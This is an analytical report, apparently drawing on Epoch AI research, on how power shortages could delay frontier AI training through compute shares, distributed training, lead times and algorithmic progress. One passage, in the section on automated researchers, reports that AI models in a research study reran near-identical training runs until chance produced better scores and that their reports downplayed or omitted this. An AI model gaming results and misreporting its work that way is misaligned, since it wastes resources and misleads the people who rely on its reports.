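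These are shares of a year's spending, while the 80% is a share of the chips in use at one time. A 100-day training run that takes 9.6% of a year's research computing occupies 35% of the research chips while it runs, and one that takes 22.6% occupies 82%. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving users, so research took about 60% of the total. At that ratio, final training would occupy 21% to 50% of all a developer's chips. These are high estimates, because they treat all of a year's final training runs as one. EPRI's report with Epoch AI gives a similar figure, with AI power demand split roughly equally between training, experiments and serving users.

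| Factor | 2024 estimate | Range suggested by later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Power for US AI in 2030 | 30 GW | 50–100 GW |
| Share of the largest company | 33% | 14–30% |
| Share of that for one training run | 80% | 20–50% |
| Power for the largest training run | 8 GW | 1.4–15 GW |

Values near the middle of the new ranges (75 GW, 22% and 35%) give about 6 GW. The 2024 estimates were too low for the total and too high for the shares, and these errors mostly cancel. With Rubin chips, 6 GW would support a training run of about 1 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, or just over 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 216 days. Epoch AI's original target for 2030 is therefore still feasible, and chips better than Rubin would leave some room for a power shortfall.

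### Forecasts and actual training runs

A year after its first estimate, Epoch AI worked with EPRI on a forecast of how much power developers would want for their largest training runs. It used a simple relation:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

With past growth rates, this gives 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3-fold a year. EPRI expected growth of 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year from then on, which would take the largest training runs from 100–150 MW in 2025 to 1–2 GW in 2028 and 4–16 GW in 2030. The upper end is high because clusters would have to grow faster if training runs can't get much longer. Many already lasted more than 100 days, and developers want to start again when better methods appear. EPRI noted that companies might instead accept slower growth in training compute.

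Single sites have kept up with this forecast so far. The record for power at one site, which Epoch AI finds doubling every ten months, rose from 237 MW in August 2024 to 1,037 MW in October 2026. That reached the low end of the range Epoch AI gave for a campus in 2030, four years early. But the largest site now under construction, Fairwater in Wisconsin, will have only 2,263 MW in May 2028, while the ten-month trend would give almost 3,900 MW. A larger site could still appear, because Epoch AI lists planned data centers only after construction has started. If none does, developers who want more than about 2,000 MW in 2028 will have to combine sites.

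Training runs have grown more slowly than the sites. The largest run known in October 2025 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly three times what fourfold yearly growth from Llama 3.1 would give for mid-2025. *Power & grid demand*, a website that republishes Epoch AI's data, has continued to list Grok 4 as the largest since then. It lists GPT-5 at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the earlier GPT-4.5. Fourfold yearly growth would give 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in December 2026, so if Grok 4 still holds the record, the largest run has fallen to less than half of what that growth rate would give. Developers publish little about their training, and one may have passed Grok 4 without saying so.

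Developers had enough power for larger training runs and apparently used it for other things, so power does not explain the slowdown. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026. With 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization, that site alone could perform 7.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, 15 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

One of those things is reinforcement learning. Developers traditionally put nearly all their training compute into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. EPRI expected total training compute to keep growing at the old rate, because reinforcement learning also improves with scale.

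A gigawatt yields less computation in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because reinforcement learning spends much of its computing on generating attempts, which uses chips less fully. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining and at most 20% for reinforcement learning. If the 6 GW training run achieved 15% utilization instead of 40%, it would perform less than 4 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. But separate sites can generate attempts without constantly exchanging data, so a developer can more easily use power wherever it is available.

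### Taking computing from users and experiments

Since final training uses perhaps a third of a developer's chips, the developer could protect it during a shortage by cutting everything else. The largest loss of computing that would leave the training run intact is

1 − (usual share of the training run ÷ highest possible share)

If a training run usually uses 35% of a developer's computing and could use at most the 80% that Epoch AI assumed, the developer could lose 56% of its computing before it had to shrink the run. That limit is 75% if the usual share is 20%, and 38% if it is 50%. Morgan Stanley's 32 GW gap is 34% of new demand, which is below all three limits.

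In the middle case, a developer that lost 34% of its computing would have to cut experiments and service to users by about half to protect its largest training run. It could spare users by cutting experiments further, but that might slow the search for better training methods, which a later section covers.

Cutting service would reduce the developer's revenue. Suppose the shortage leaves a 6 GW training run 2 GW short, and the developer makes up the difference with chips that were serving users. At the rents Patel quoted, 2 GW of computing would rent for $5.5 billion to $8.2 billion over 100 days. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about 1.7 times what it spent on computing to serve users. At that ratio, the developer would lose $9 billion to $14 billion in sales. That is much less than the $240 billion to $300 billion that computing equipment for 6 GW costs, so a developer that had already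 bought the equipment would probably accept the loss if it thought the next model was important.

A developer may also be unable to move to research the chips that serve its customers on Amazon, Google or Microsoft, through which many people use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Computing is already short. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not buying enough to meet demand. A developer that turned away more customers could lose them to a competitor, along with the money for its next data center.

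Developers can also get computing from companies that aren't training frontier models. More than half of the world's AI computing was outside the five leading developers at the end of 2025, and some of it is for rent. Even SpaceXAI, itself a leading developer, has rented out a site. It owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. In a shortage, rents would rise and less profitable uses of AI would lose computing first.

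A developer can do all of this only once. Raising the largest training run's share of the developer's chips from 35% to 80% makes the run 2.3 times as large, while EPRI forecasts that the power for the largest runs will grow 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold every year. If a developer's power stopped growing, using the extra chips would keep its largest run on the forecast path for nine months to a year. After that, the run could grow only as fast as the chips improved.

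### Training for longer

A developer can also make up for missing power by training for longer. A training run planned for 100 days that loses 34% of its power takes 152 days, so the model is 52 days late. The developer does not have to serve fewer customers or cancel experiments, but the chips are not free for the next project until the run ends.

The pace of research limits how long a training run can usefully last. Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that runs would last two to nine months and thought they were unlikely to exceed a year, because a developer that starts later can use better methods and chips and still finish first. The 6 GW estimate is already based on a 216-day run by 2030, so a developer that follows that plan would have used most of the possible increase in training time before the shortage began.

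### Training across many sites

If no single site has enough power, a developer can split the training across several. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025, describes a 10 GW design that would place data centers beside 23 gas plants in the eastern United States and connect them with a 4,800 km ring of fiber-optic cable. Each plant has 300 to 800 MW of capacity that it seldom uses.

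The design relies on a method called data parallelism:

1. Every site keeps a full copy of the model.
2. The developer divides each batch of training text among the sites in proportion to their computing capacity.
3. Each site calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, should change to improve its predictions on that text.
4. The sites exchange and combine these results, and every site makes the same update to its copy.

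The sites have to repeat the exchange after every batch, so it must be quick. Epoch AI considered a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Bigger batches mean fewer exchanges, but Epoch AI estimated that beyond about 1.1 billion tokens, increasing the batch size adds little to what the model learns. At that size, training takes 1.8 million batches, so the sites have about 4.8 seconds for each if they are to finish in 100 days.

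Epoch AI allowed another quarter of a second for the exchange. The difficulty is the volume of data, since light in a fiber covers the 4,800 km in 24 milliseconds. Each link would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. At that speed, an exchange takes about 220 milliseconds. The training run would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times as many as Grok 4's, and take at most five days longer than it would on a single campus.

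The network would cost about $410 million, of which $290 million is for fiber and $120 million is for switches. The data centers would cost around $90 billion and their servers another $150 billion, so the network would add well under 1% to their combined cost.

Companies have already split training across sites on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar method in May 2025 on a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centers 1,000 km apart. No one is known to have tried it with dozens of sites. Each link between sites could fail, and a developer would need permits for cables across many states. A future training method might also require much more communication than today's, which would favor a single campus. For these reasons, Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites up to about a gigawatt and to split training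 among several when they want more than 10 GW.

Splitting a training run across sites can greatly shorten the wait for power. Grid operators take over 55 months to process requests above 200 MW, and many places that can't supply 5 GW could supply a few hundred megawatts. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes dividing a 10 GW run into ten blocks of about a gigawatt, a size New Carlisle has already reached.

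But joining sites together generates no electricity. The 23-site design has spare capacity because most of those plants run only when demand peaks. The one with the most to spare, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces 2% of what it could over a year. A data center beside it would have to use less power on the days when the grid needs the plant, and Epoch AI concedes that these plants are unlikely to supply so much power.

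A developer also has to control enough sites. The five largest planned US sites will have about 9.1 GW of IT power between them if they open on schedule by the end of 2028, but they have five different owners. OpenAI could combine Fairwater in Wisconsin, which it shares with Microsoft, and its Project Jupiter site in New Mexico for a total of about 4 GW, though Project Jupiter may not have power until 2029. Distributed training therefore helps most when power is scarce only in particular places, because a developer that is short of power at all its sites has no spare power to combine.

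### Building abroad

US companies can also put chips in countries with power to spare. Lowering the US share of new chips from 60% to 50% would cut US power demand by about 11 GW, a third of the shortfall Morgan Stanley forecast in October.

The foreign sites now under construction are much smaller than that. OpenAI's largest is Stargate UAE, where Epoch AI expects the equivalent of 250,000 H100s in December 2026 and 2 million by January 2028. Microsoft is due to have the equivalent of 470,000 at a site in Sines, Portugal, by September 2027. Together, the two sites would have about two-thirds of the computing capacity that Meta plans at its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Judging by Hyperion's ratio of chips to power, the two sites would need a little over 1 GW of IT power in total.

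Companies could build more sites abroad, but not immediately. Stargate UAE had no computing capacity in June 2025. Its first phase will have taken about 18 months from then, and the full 2 million should take two and a half years. A company that starts looking abroad only when its US power fails to arrive in 2028 would get little computing capacity there before 2030.

Foreign sites are also hard to include in a US training run. Signals cross the Atlantic quickly enough, but the cables can't carry the data, because the design above needs 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable on every link. A site in Portugal could more easily serve users or generate attempts for reinforcement learning, which would free US chips for pretraining. This stops freeing more chips once a company has moved all the work that can run separately.

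In April 2026, Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, although it probably wouldn't stop the buildout. A company that relies on the Gulf to make up for a US power shortage could therefore face delays in both places at once.

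## Turning lost computing into a delay

A claim that a power shortage will slow AI by six months could mean that every later model comes six months late, that only the models due during the shortage are that late, or that the delay starts at six months and keeps growing.

The delay to an AI milestone is the extra time companies need to reach the computing capacity it requires. On the date they would otherwise have reached that capacity, the power shortage leaves them with only part of it. The length of the delay depends on how much capacity is missing on that date and how fast it grows afterward.

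The table applies this definition to four kinds of shortage. It assumes that computing would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, which is how fast additions of AI computing capacity have grown since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Each column gives the delay in months for a different original due date.

| Effect of the shortage | Due at the start | Due 1 year later | Due 2 years later | Due 4 years later |
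|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computing arrives six months late | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 40% of computing is missing, then growth is normal | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Growth slows to 1.58-fold a year | 0 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 40% of computing is missing, but companies catch up within a year | 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### A one-time loss

If every data center opens six months late, companies always have the amount of computing they had planned to have six months earlier. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year, that is 63% of what they had planned to have by then. Every later milestone also comes six months late, so there is no need to convert the lost computing into a delay.

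Forecasts of a shortage usually give the missing amount instead of the lateness. Suppose companies lose part of their computing once, and it then grows at its usual pace from the lower level. If r is the fraction they still have and g is the yearly growth factor, then

delay in years = ln(1/r) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln(g) is called the log growth rate. If 40% of the computing is missing, r is 0.6 and ln(1/r) is 0.51. For 2.5-fold annual growth, ln(g) is 0.92, so the delay is 0.56 years, or 6.7 months. A loss of 60% would cause a delay of exactly a year, because it would leave companies with 40% of their planned computing, which is what they had a year earlier.

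| Computing missing | Delay at 4-fold growth (months) | Delay at 2.5-fold growth (months) | Delay at 1.82-fold growth (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| 40% | 4.4 | 6.7 | 10.2 |
| 60% | 7.9 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 21.1 | 32.3 |

OpenAI achieved roughly fourfold growth in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Companies would reach the 1.82-fold rate if their power grew by 30% a year and their chips did 40% more computing per watt each year.

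The formula should use the growth rate during the recovery, which may be much lower than the rate before the shortage. A shortage severe enough to remove 40% of computing would probably also slow the growth that follows. If computing then grows 1.82-fold a year, the 40% loss causes a delay of about 10 months instead of 6.7. That figure applies only to milestones due when the loss occurs. If computing would otherwise have kept growing 2.5-fold a year, companies fall further behind over time, and a milestone due one year after the loss comes about 17 months late.

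These figures include only computing, and better algorithms could shorten the delay. If algorithms tripled the value of each FLOP every year regardless of the shortage, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year, and a 40% loss of computing would cause a delay of three months. But the shortage could also slow algorithmic progress, as the next section discusses.

### Slower growth

A shortage that lowers the growth rate itself can cause much longer delays. Suppose the log growth rate halves, from 0.92 to 0.46. Computing then grows 1.58-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and doubles every 18 months instead of every nine. A milestone that was four years away requires 39 times as much computing as companies have now. At the slower pace they need eight years to get there, so it comes four years late. In general,

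delay = years until the milestone was due × (old log growth rate ÷ new log growth rate − 1)

"Growth halves" can also mean that the yearly percentage halves, from 150% to 75%. Computing then grows 1.75-fold a year and the same milestone comes about two and a half years late, so it helps to check which meaning a forecaster intends. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the logarithmic meaning when it argues that halving compute growth would halve the growth of time horizons. A later section covers this forecast.

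A temporary slowdown has the same lasting effect as a one-time loss of computing. Suppose companies plan to increase their computing 2.5-fold a year, but a power shortage halves the log growth rate from 2028 to 2030. They would then have 40% of the computing they had planned for 2030. If the shortage ended that year and growth returned to 2.5-fold a year, every later AI milestone would come one year late.

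Repeated waits can also add up. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) compares several ways of deliberately slowing AI, using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, postponing one large training run by six weeks while research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. Waiting 60 to 90 days before using each improved model to help develop the next one has a much larger effect. Starting this in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A power shortage is more like the repeated wait if companies face a new queue for power each time they expand.

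### Catching up

If the power arrives late but in full, companies may return to their original path. Milestones due during the shortage would then come late, but later ones would come on time. Suppose the shortfall in computing shrinks from 40% at the start of a year to zero at the end. A milestone due at the start would come 4.3 months late, one due in the middle about two months late, and one due at the end on time.

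To catch up this quickly, companies have to increase their computing about 4.2-fold in a year when the original path grows 2.5-fold. They can do so only if the chips already exist or factories can make extra ones. One company with a late site may get them easily, by using chips it has stored or outbidding others for new ones. The whole industry would find it much harder after a national shortage, because buyers who knew their sites had no power would have ordered fewer chips.

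The record for computing at a single site may show a partial recovery of this kind, whatever caused the interruption. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to become much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when several larger ones should open. On the trend since 2024, a site equivalent to 2 million H100s was due around March 2027, but Epoch AI expected the first in October, seven months late. A site equivalent to 3.5 million was due in late August 2027, and Epoch AI expected it in November, less than three months late. Any of these dates could easily be off by a few months, so the shorter delay is only suggestive evidence of a recovery.

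A company that catches up in computing capacity does not recover the FLOP it lost in the meantime. Once it has all its chips again, it can start its next large training run on schedule, but it has missed the experiments it would have run during the shortage, and those might have improved the next model.

### Edelman and Ho's lead-time model

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that growth in computing will slow because larger AI projects have longer lead times. Lead time is the time from planning a project for a new model to deploying the model. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about six months, and a $3 billion data center takes one to two years. A project of $10 billion to $30 billion may need its own large power plant and takes two to three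 years. A $300 billion project may require chipmakers to build new factories, which takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time.

A longer lead time slows growth because, in their view, investors will not commit a trillion dollars all at once. They will pay for one expansion, see how much revenue it brings in, and then decide on the next. Each expansion has to wait for the previous one, so the delays add up.

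Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing in 2025 and that the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

A simple calculation comes close to this result. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of the way to a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale, so it adds about four months to the lead time. Five such increases would take $15 billion to about $770 billion. On the original trend, each increase takes 12 months, for a total of five years. With the added lead time, the increases take 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 months, for a total of ten years. The delay grows from four months after the first increase to two years after the third and five years after the fifth.

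Most of that delay occurs only if companies wait for one expansion to finish before starting the next. If they kept ordering on the original schedule, the trillion-dollar cluster would be late only by the increase in lead time, about 1.8 years. If they anticipated the longer lead times and ordered earlier, it might not be late.

Edelman and Ho raise some of these doubts themselves. Investors might not have to wait for revenue if better tests showed in advance how useful a model would be. Companies could apply for permits before they had the money. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, which shows that a determined builder can go much faster than usual. A government could pay for a crash program, and robots might eventually speed up construction. On the other hand, they may have missed other bottlenecks, such as training enough workers.

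They also say each tenfold increase might add only four months of lead time instead of eight, although their main estimate is about a year. At four months, the simple calculation gives a delay of less than two years for the trillion-dollar cluster. Their forecast also covers a company's total computing, not its largest training run. They thought training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if developers devoted a larger share of their chips to training.

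### Compute growth in 2026

Growth has not slowed so far. Under the simple version of the lead-time model, OpenAI's computing should have grown only about 1.8-fold in the first year. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 total. Outside forecasters cited by Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to end the year with 5 to 6 GW each, roughly quadrupling their computing. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

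Some investors have also been willing to pay before seeing results. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for US data centers in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI has identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing the plan, and lenders provided much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. This weakens the idea that each expansion must wait for returns on the previous one, at least for projects of this size.

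OpenAI's plans imply slower growth later in the decade. The company expects to spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 through 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). If $50 billion of that falls in 2026, spending has to grow by an average of only about 65% a year afterward. The earlier target was $600 billion, but part of the increase may come from counting more kinds of spending.

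OpenAI's power plans show a similar slowdown. It expects its data centers to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and it told investors that it planned to have 30 GW by 2030, according to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. If OpenAI has 12 GW at the end of 2027 and 30 GW at the end of 2030, its power will grow by 36% a year. If its chips also improve by 40% a year, its computing would grow about 1.9-fold a year, less than half its recent log growth rate.

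Anthropic's commitments are harder to interpret. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the company has told regulators it expects to spend more than $895 billion, with about $448 billion of it due before the end of 2030. That averages a little over $100 billion a year, a rate Anthropic would pass by mid-2027 if its spending kept quadrupling. But Anthropic can sign more contracts, so the total is closer to a minimum than a forecast.

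Even with slower growth, OpenAI could have a trillion dollars' worth of computing well before 2035. At Patel's price of $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, a trillion dollars buys 20 to 25 GW, which OpenAI would reach between late 2029 and mid-2030 on the path above. This counts only partly against the lead-time model, because Edelman and Ho's starting figure looks low. At the same price, the 1.9 GW that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 was worth $76 billion to $95 billion. From that starting point, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars in early 2029 if it grew 2.2-fold a year, and in early 2031 under the lead-time model. OpenAI's plan falls about halfway between those dates.

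OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Their growth may slow once they can't increase that share much further, a limit that has little to do with lead times. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow little faster than the world's total supply. For the two to keep quadrupling their computing, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year from about $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

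If growth slows for such reasons, companies will want less new power, so a shortage will do less damage in that respect. But any computing they lose will take longer to replace. A 40% loss that would delay OpenAI by 4.4 months at fourfold growth would delay it by more than nine months at 1.9-fold growth.

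## Whether less computing also slows algorithmic progress

A 40% loss of computing would delay frontier AI by 6.7 months. Better algorithms can shorten that delay to less than three months, but only if companies keep finding them at the usual pace. Companies also use chips to find and test algorithms, and if that work slows in proportion to the lost computing, the delay stays at 6.7 months.

### Two bounds on the delay

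The log growth rate of effective compute is g_C + g_A, where g_C is the rate for computing and g_A is the rate for algorithms. L is the size of a one-time loss of computing and equals ln(1/r) from the earlier formula.

If the shortage has no effect on algorithms, companies make up the loss at the combined rate:

shortest delay in years = L ÷ (g_C + g_A)

If algorithmic progress depends entirely on computing, a company with the computing of six months earlier will eventually also have the algorithms of six months earlier. Algorithms then can't help it catch up:

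longest delay in years = L ÷ g_C

If computing grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, then g_C is 0.92 and g_A is 1.25. For a 40% loss, L is 0.51 and the delay is between 2.8 and 6.7 months. At these growth rates, the longest delay is 2.4 times the shortest, whatever the size of the loss.

The difference is larger if the shortage slows growth instead. In the earlier example where the log growth rate of computing halves, the four-year delay falls to about 13 months if algorithms keep improving as before.

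The delay also takes time to reach its full length, because companies keep the algorithms they have already found. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard equation from economics in which the pace of algorithmic progress depends on the computing available for experiments and on how hard the remaining ideas are to find. Under this equation, if experiments don't duplicate one another, a 40% loss of computing delays a milestone due when the loss begins by 3.6 months. A milestone due a year later comes 5.5 months late, and one due two years later comes 6.2 months late. If the missing computing then arrived, the gap in algorithms would roughly halve every nine months, because companies would be looking for ideas they would otherwise have found already.

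### How fast algorithms improve

The shortest delay depends on the speed of algorithmic progress, and estimates of it vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) accounts for 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests, estimates about sixfold. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. His guess covers all training, including the later stages that most other estimates largely miss.

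| Yearly gain from algorithms | Shortest delay after a 40% loss (months) | Longest delay ÷ shortest |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 3.5-fold | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 6-fold | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 10-fold | 1.9 | 3.5 |

The longest delay is 6.7 months in every row. The faster algorithms have been improving, the more it matters whether they would keep improving without the chips.

These estimates are uncertain because developers rarely publish how much computing they used. The usual method is to measure how quickly the training compute for models of similar ability falls, but a few unusual models can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate lasted a year, efficiency would rise more than 200-million-fold. A sounder comparison is between GPT-3 and the much newer gpt-oss-20b, which used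 the same amount of training compute. Ho reports that this comparison implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

### Gains that grow with scale

Algorithmic progress could come from theoretical insights, from methods that work only on enough hardware, or from trial and error that takes computing. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* notes that algorithms for chess and several other problems have improved about as fast as hardware. The last two sources would explain the similar rates, because hardware growth drives both, but theoretical insights would not.

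Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains from better algorithms in language models depend on the amount of computing used. They removed modern features from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most features saved less than half the computing. They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, which took more computing for both designs. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the computing needed by a factor of 352.

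Together, the algorithmic changes examined in the paper could explain a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from switching to Transformers and better balancing model size against training data, both of which help more as training runs grow. The paper concludes that limits on energy or chips could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

In the delay formula, g_A should measure progress relative to the methods companies use now. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of successive Transformer models rises 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer trained with the same amount of computing. If all recent progress were of this kind, g_A would be zero, and even the shortest delay would be 6.7 months.

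There are good reasons to doubt that the dependence is so strong. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and their results were extrapolated to training runs over 100,000 times as large. The experiments also didn't cover reinforcement learning or training data. Ho suspects that better data explains much of the progress, including many gains that researchers have credited to algorithms. Ho also points out that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. That is strong evidence that models can improve without larger training runs. It doesn't show that research can do without chips, since the computing available for experiments kept growing.

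### Experiments as an input to research

Experiments take up much of developers' research computing budgets. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good in small experiments but not at large scale. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most computing to find and validate.

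Heavy spending on experiments shows that companies value them, but it doesn't show how much progress companies would lose by running fewer. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that 1% more computing for experiments adds about 0.67% to research effort. They infer this from companies' budgets, reasoning that a company in a competitive market should spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes. They guess that computing takes 59% to 75% of research spending and researchers take the rest.

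Their other estimates describe OpenAI after late 2022, when computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold while algorithms became three times as efficient. Together, these numbers imply that a lasting 1% loss of computing eventually leaves algorithms about 0.64% less efficient. In general, if that percentage is e, then

delay in years = L × (1 + e) ÷ (g_C + g_A)

With e at 0.64 and the growth rates used above, a 40% loss causes a delay of 4.6 months, about halfway between the two bounds. This is a reasonable central estimate, but no one has tested it directly. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing it by giving researchers computing budgets of random sizes and comparing how much they discover.

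A second attempt to measure how much algorithmic progress depends on computing gave contradictory results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese developer DeepSeek divided their research between people and computing from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers and computing can replace each other. A value above 1 means researchers can largely make up for missing chips, while zero means the two, like drivers and trucks, work only in fixed proportions.

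Measuring computing in FLOP gave an estimate of 2.58. FLOP had become much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies had bought far more of it per employee. Measuring computing in near-frontier experiments gave an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Frontier models had grown so fast that an experiment close to their size had become more expensive, even though each FLOP was cheaper.

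Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations. They also assumed, based on one news report about OpenAI, that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. Denain and Wu's estimates suggest a much larger share for research.

The second version measures experiments by the ratio of research computing to training computing. If a power shortage cut both by 40%, a developer could run as many near-frontier experiments as before, because frontier training runs would shrink too. Algorithmic progress would slow much more if the developer cut experiments to keep its largest training run at full size.

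### Doing research with fewer chips

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) makes the fullest case against a strict dependence on computing. Davidson asks how much faster software could improve if AI provided unlimited research labor but the number of chips stayed fixed. Economists' estimates for other industries imply a limit somewhere between 2 and 100 times the current pace, and one estimate for US manufacturing implies about six times.

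Davidson thinks most of these limits are too low for AI, because researchers can run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the unpromising ones early. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. Davidson also thinks near-frontier experiments can't be essential, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world can therefore run fewer such experiments than ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

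The last argument is persuasive against the claim that only near-frontier experiments count. But total computing for research grew enormously over the same period, so we can't tell from it what would happen if that total fell.

Under Davidson's formula, with the manufacturing estimate and equal weights on labor and computing, a 40% loss of computing slows research by 24% when the two inputs are in balance. With 1,000 times as much labor, the same loss would slow it by 38%. A loss of computing would therefore slow research more once AI provides abundant labor.

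A shortage of computing could also lead researchers to work more on efficiency, and some of that work needs little computing. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, human researchers developed a method called Muon that cut the training time by 21%, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*.

DeepSeek is a weaker example than it first appears because, as Epoch AI suggests, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) may have helped it come close to OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's abilities for 3% of its training compute. But someone has to train the stronger model first, so distillation helps companies that are behind more than it helps the leaders, who would also be short of chips in a national shortage.

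### Automated researchers on the same chips

AI systems can do some of this research, but not yet all of it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training method. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

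Both models also wasted computing by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their reports downplayed or omitted this. Newer models still failed to match the human method, even though their training data probably included it. Agents like these would be a poor substitute for experiments in a shortage, because they tie up chips and people have to check everything they report.

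AI is more useful for narrower work with a measurable goal, such as making software run faster, which is what a company short of chips needs. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in the full eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

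As AI takes over more of the research, a power shortage slows algorithmic progress more, because it reduces the number of AI researchers as well as experiments. If both fell by 40%, the delay would be 5.5 months instead of 4.6, based on Ho and Whitfill's numbers. But automation also speeds up progress, which shortens the time needed to recover. If automation doubled the log growth rate of algorithms, the delay would fall to 3.5 months.

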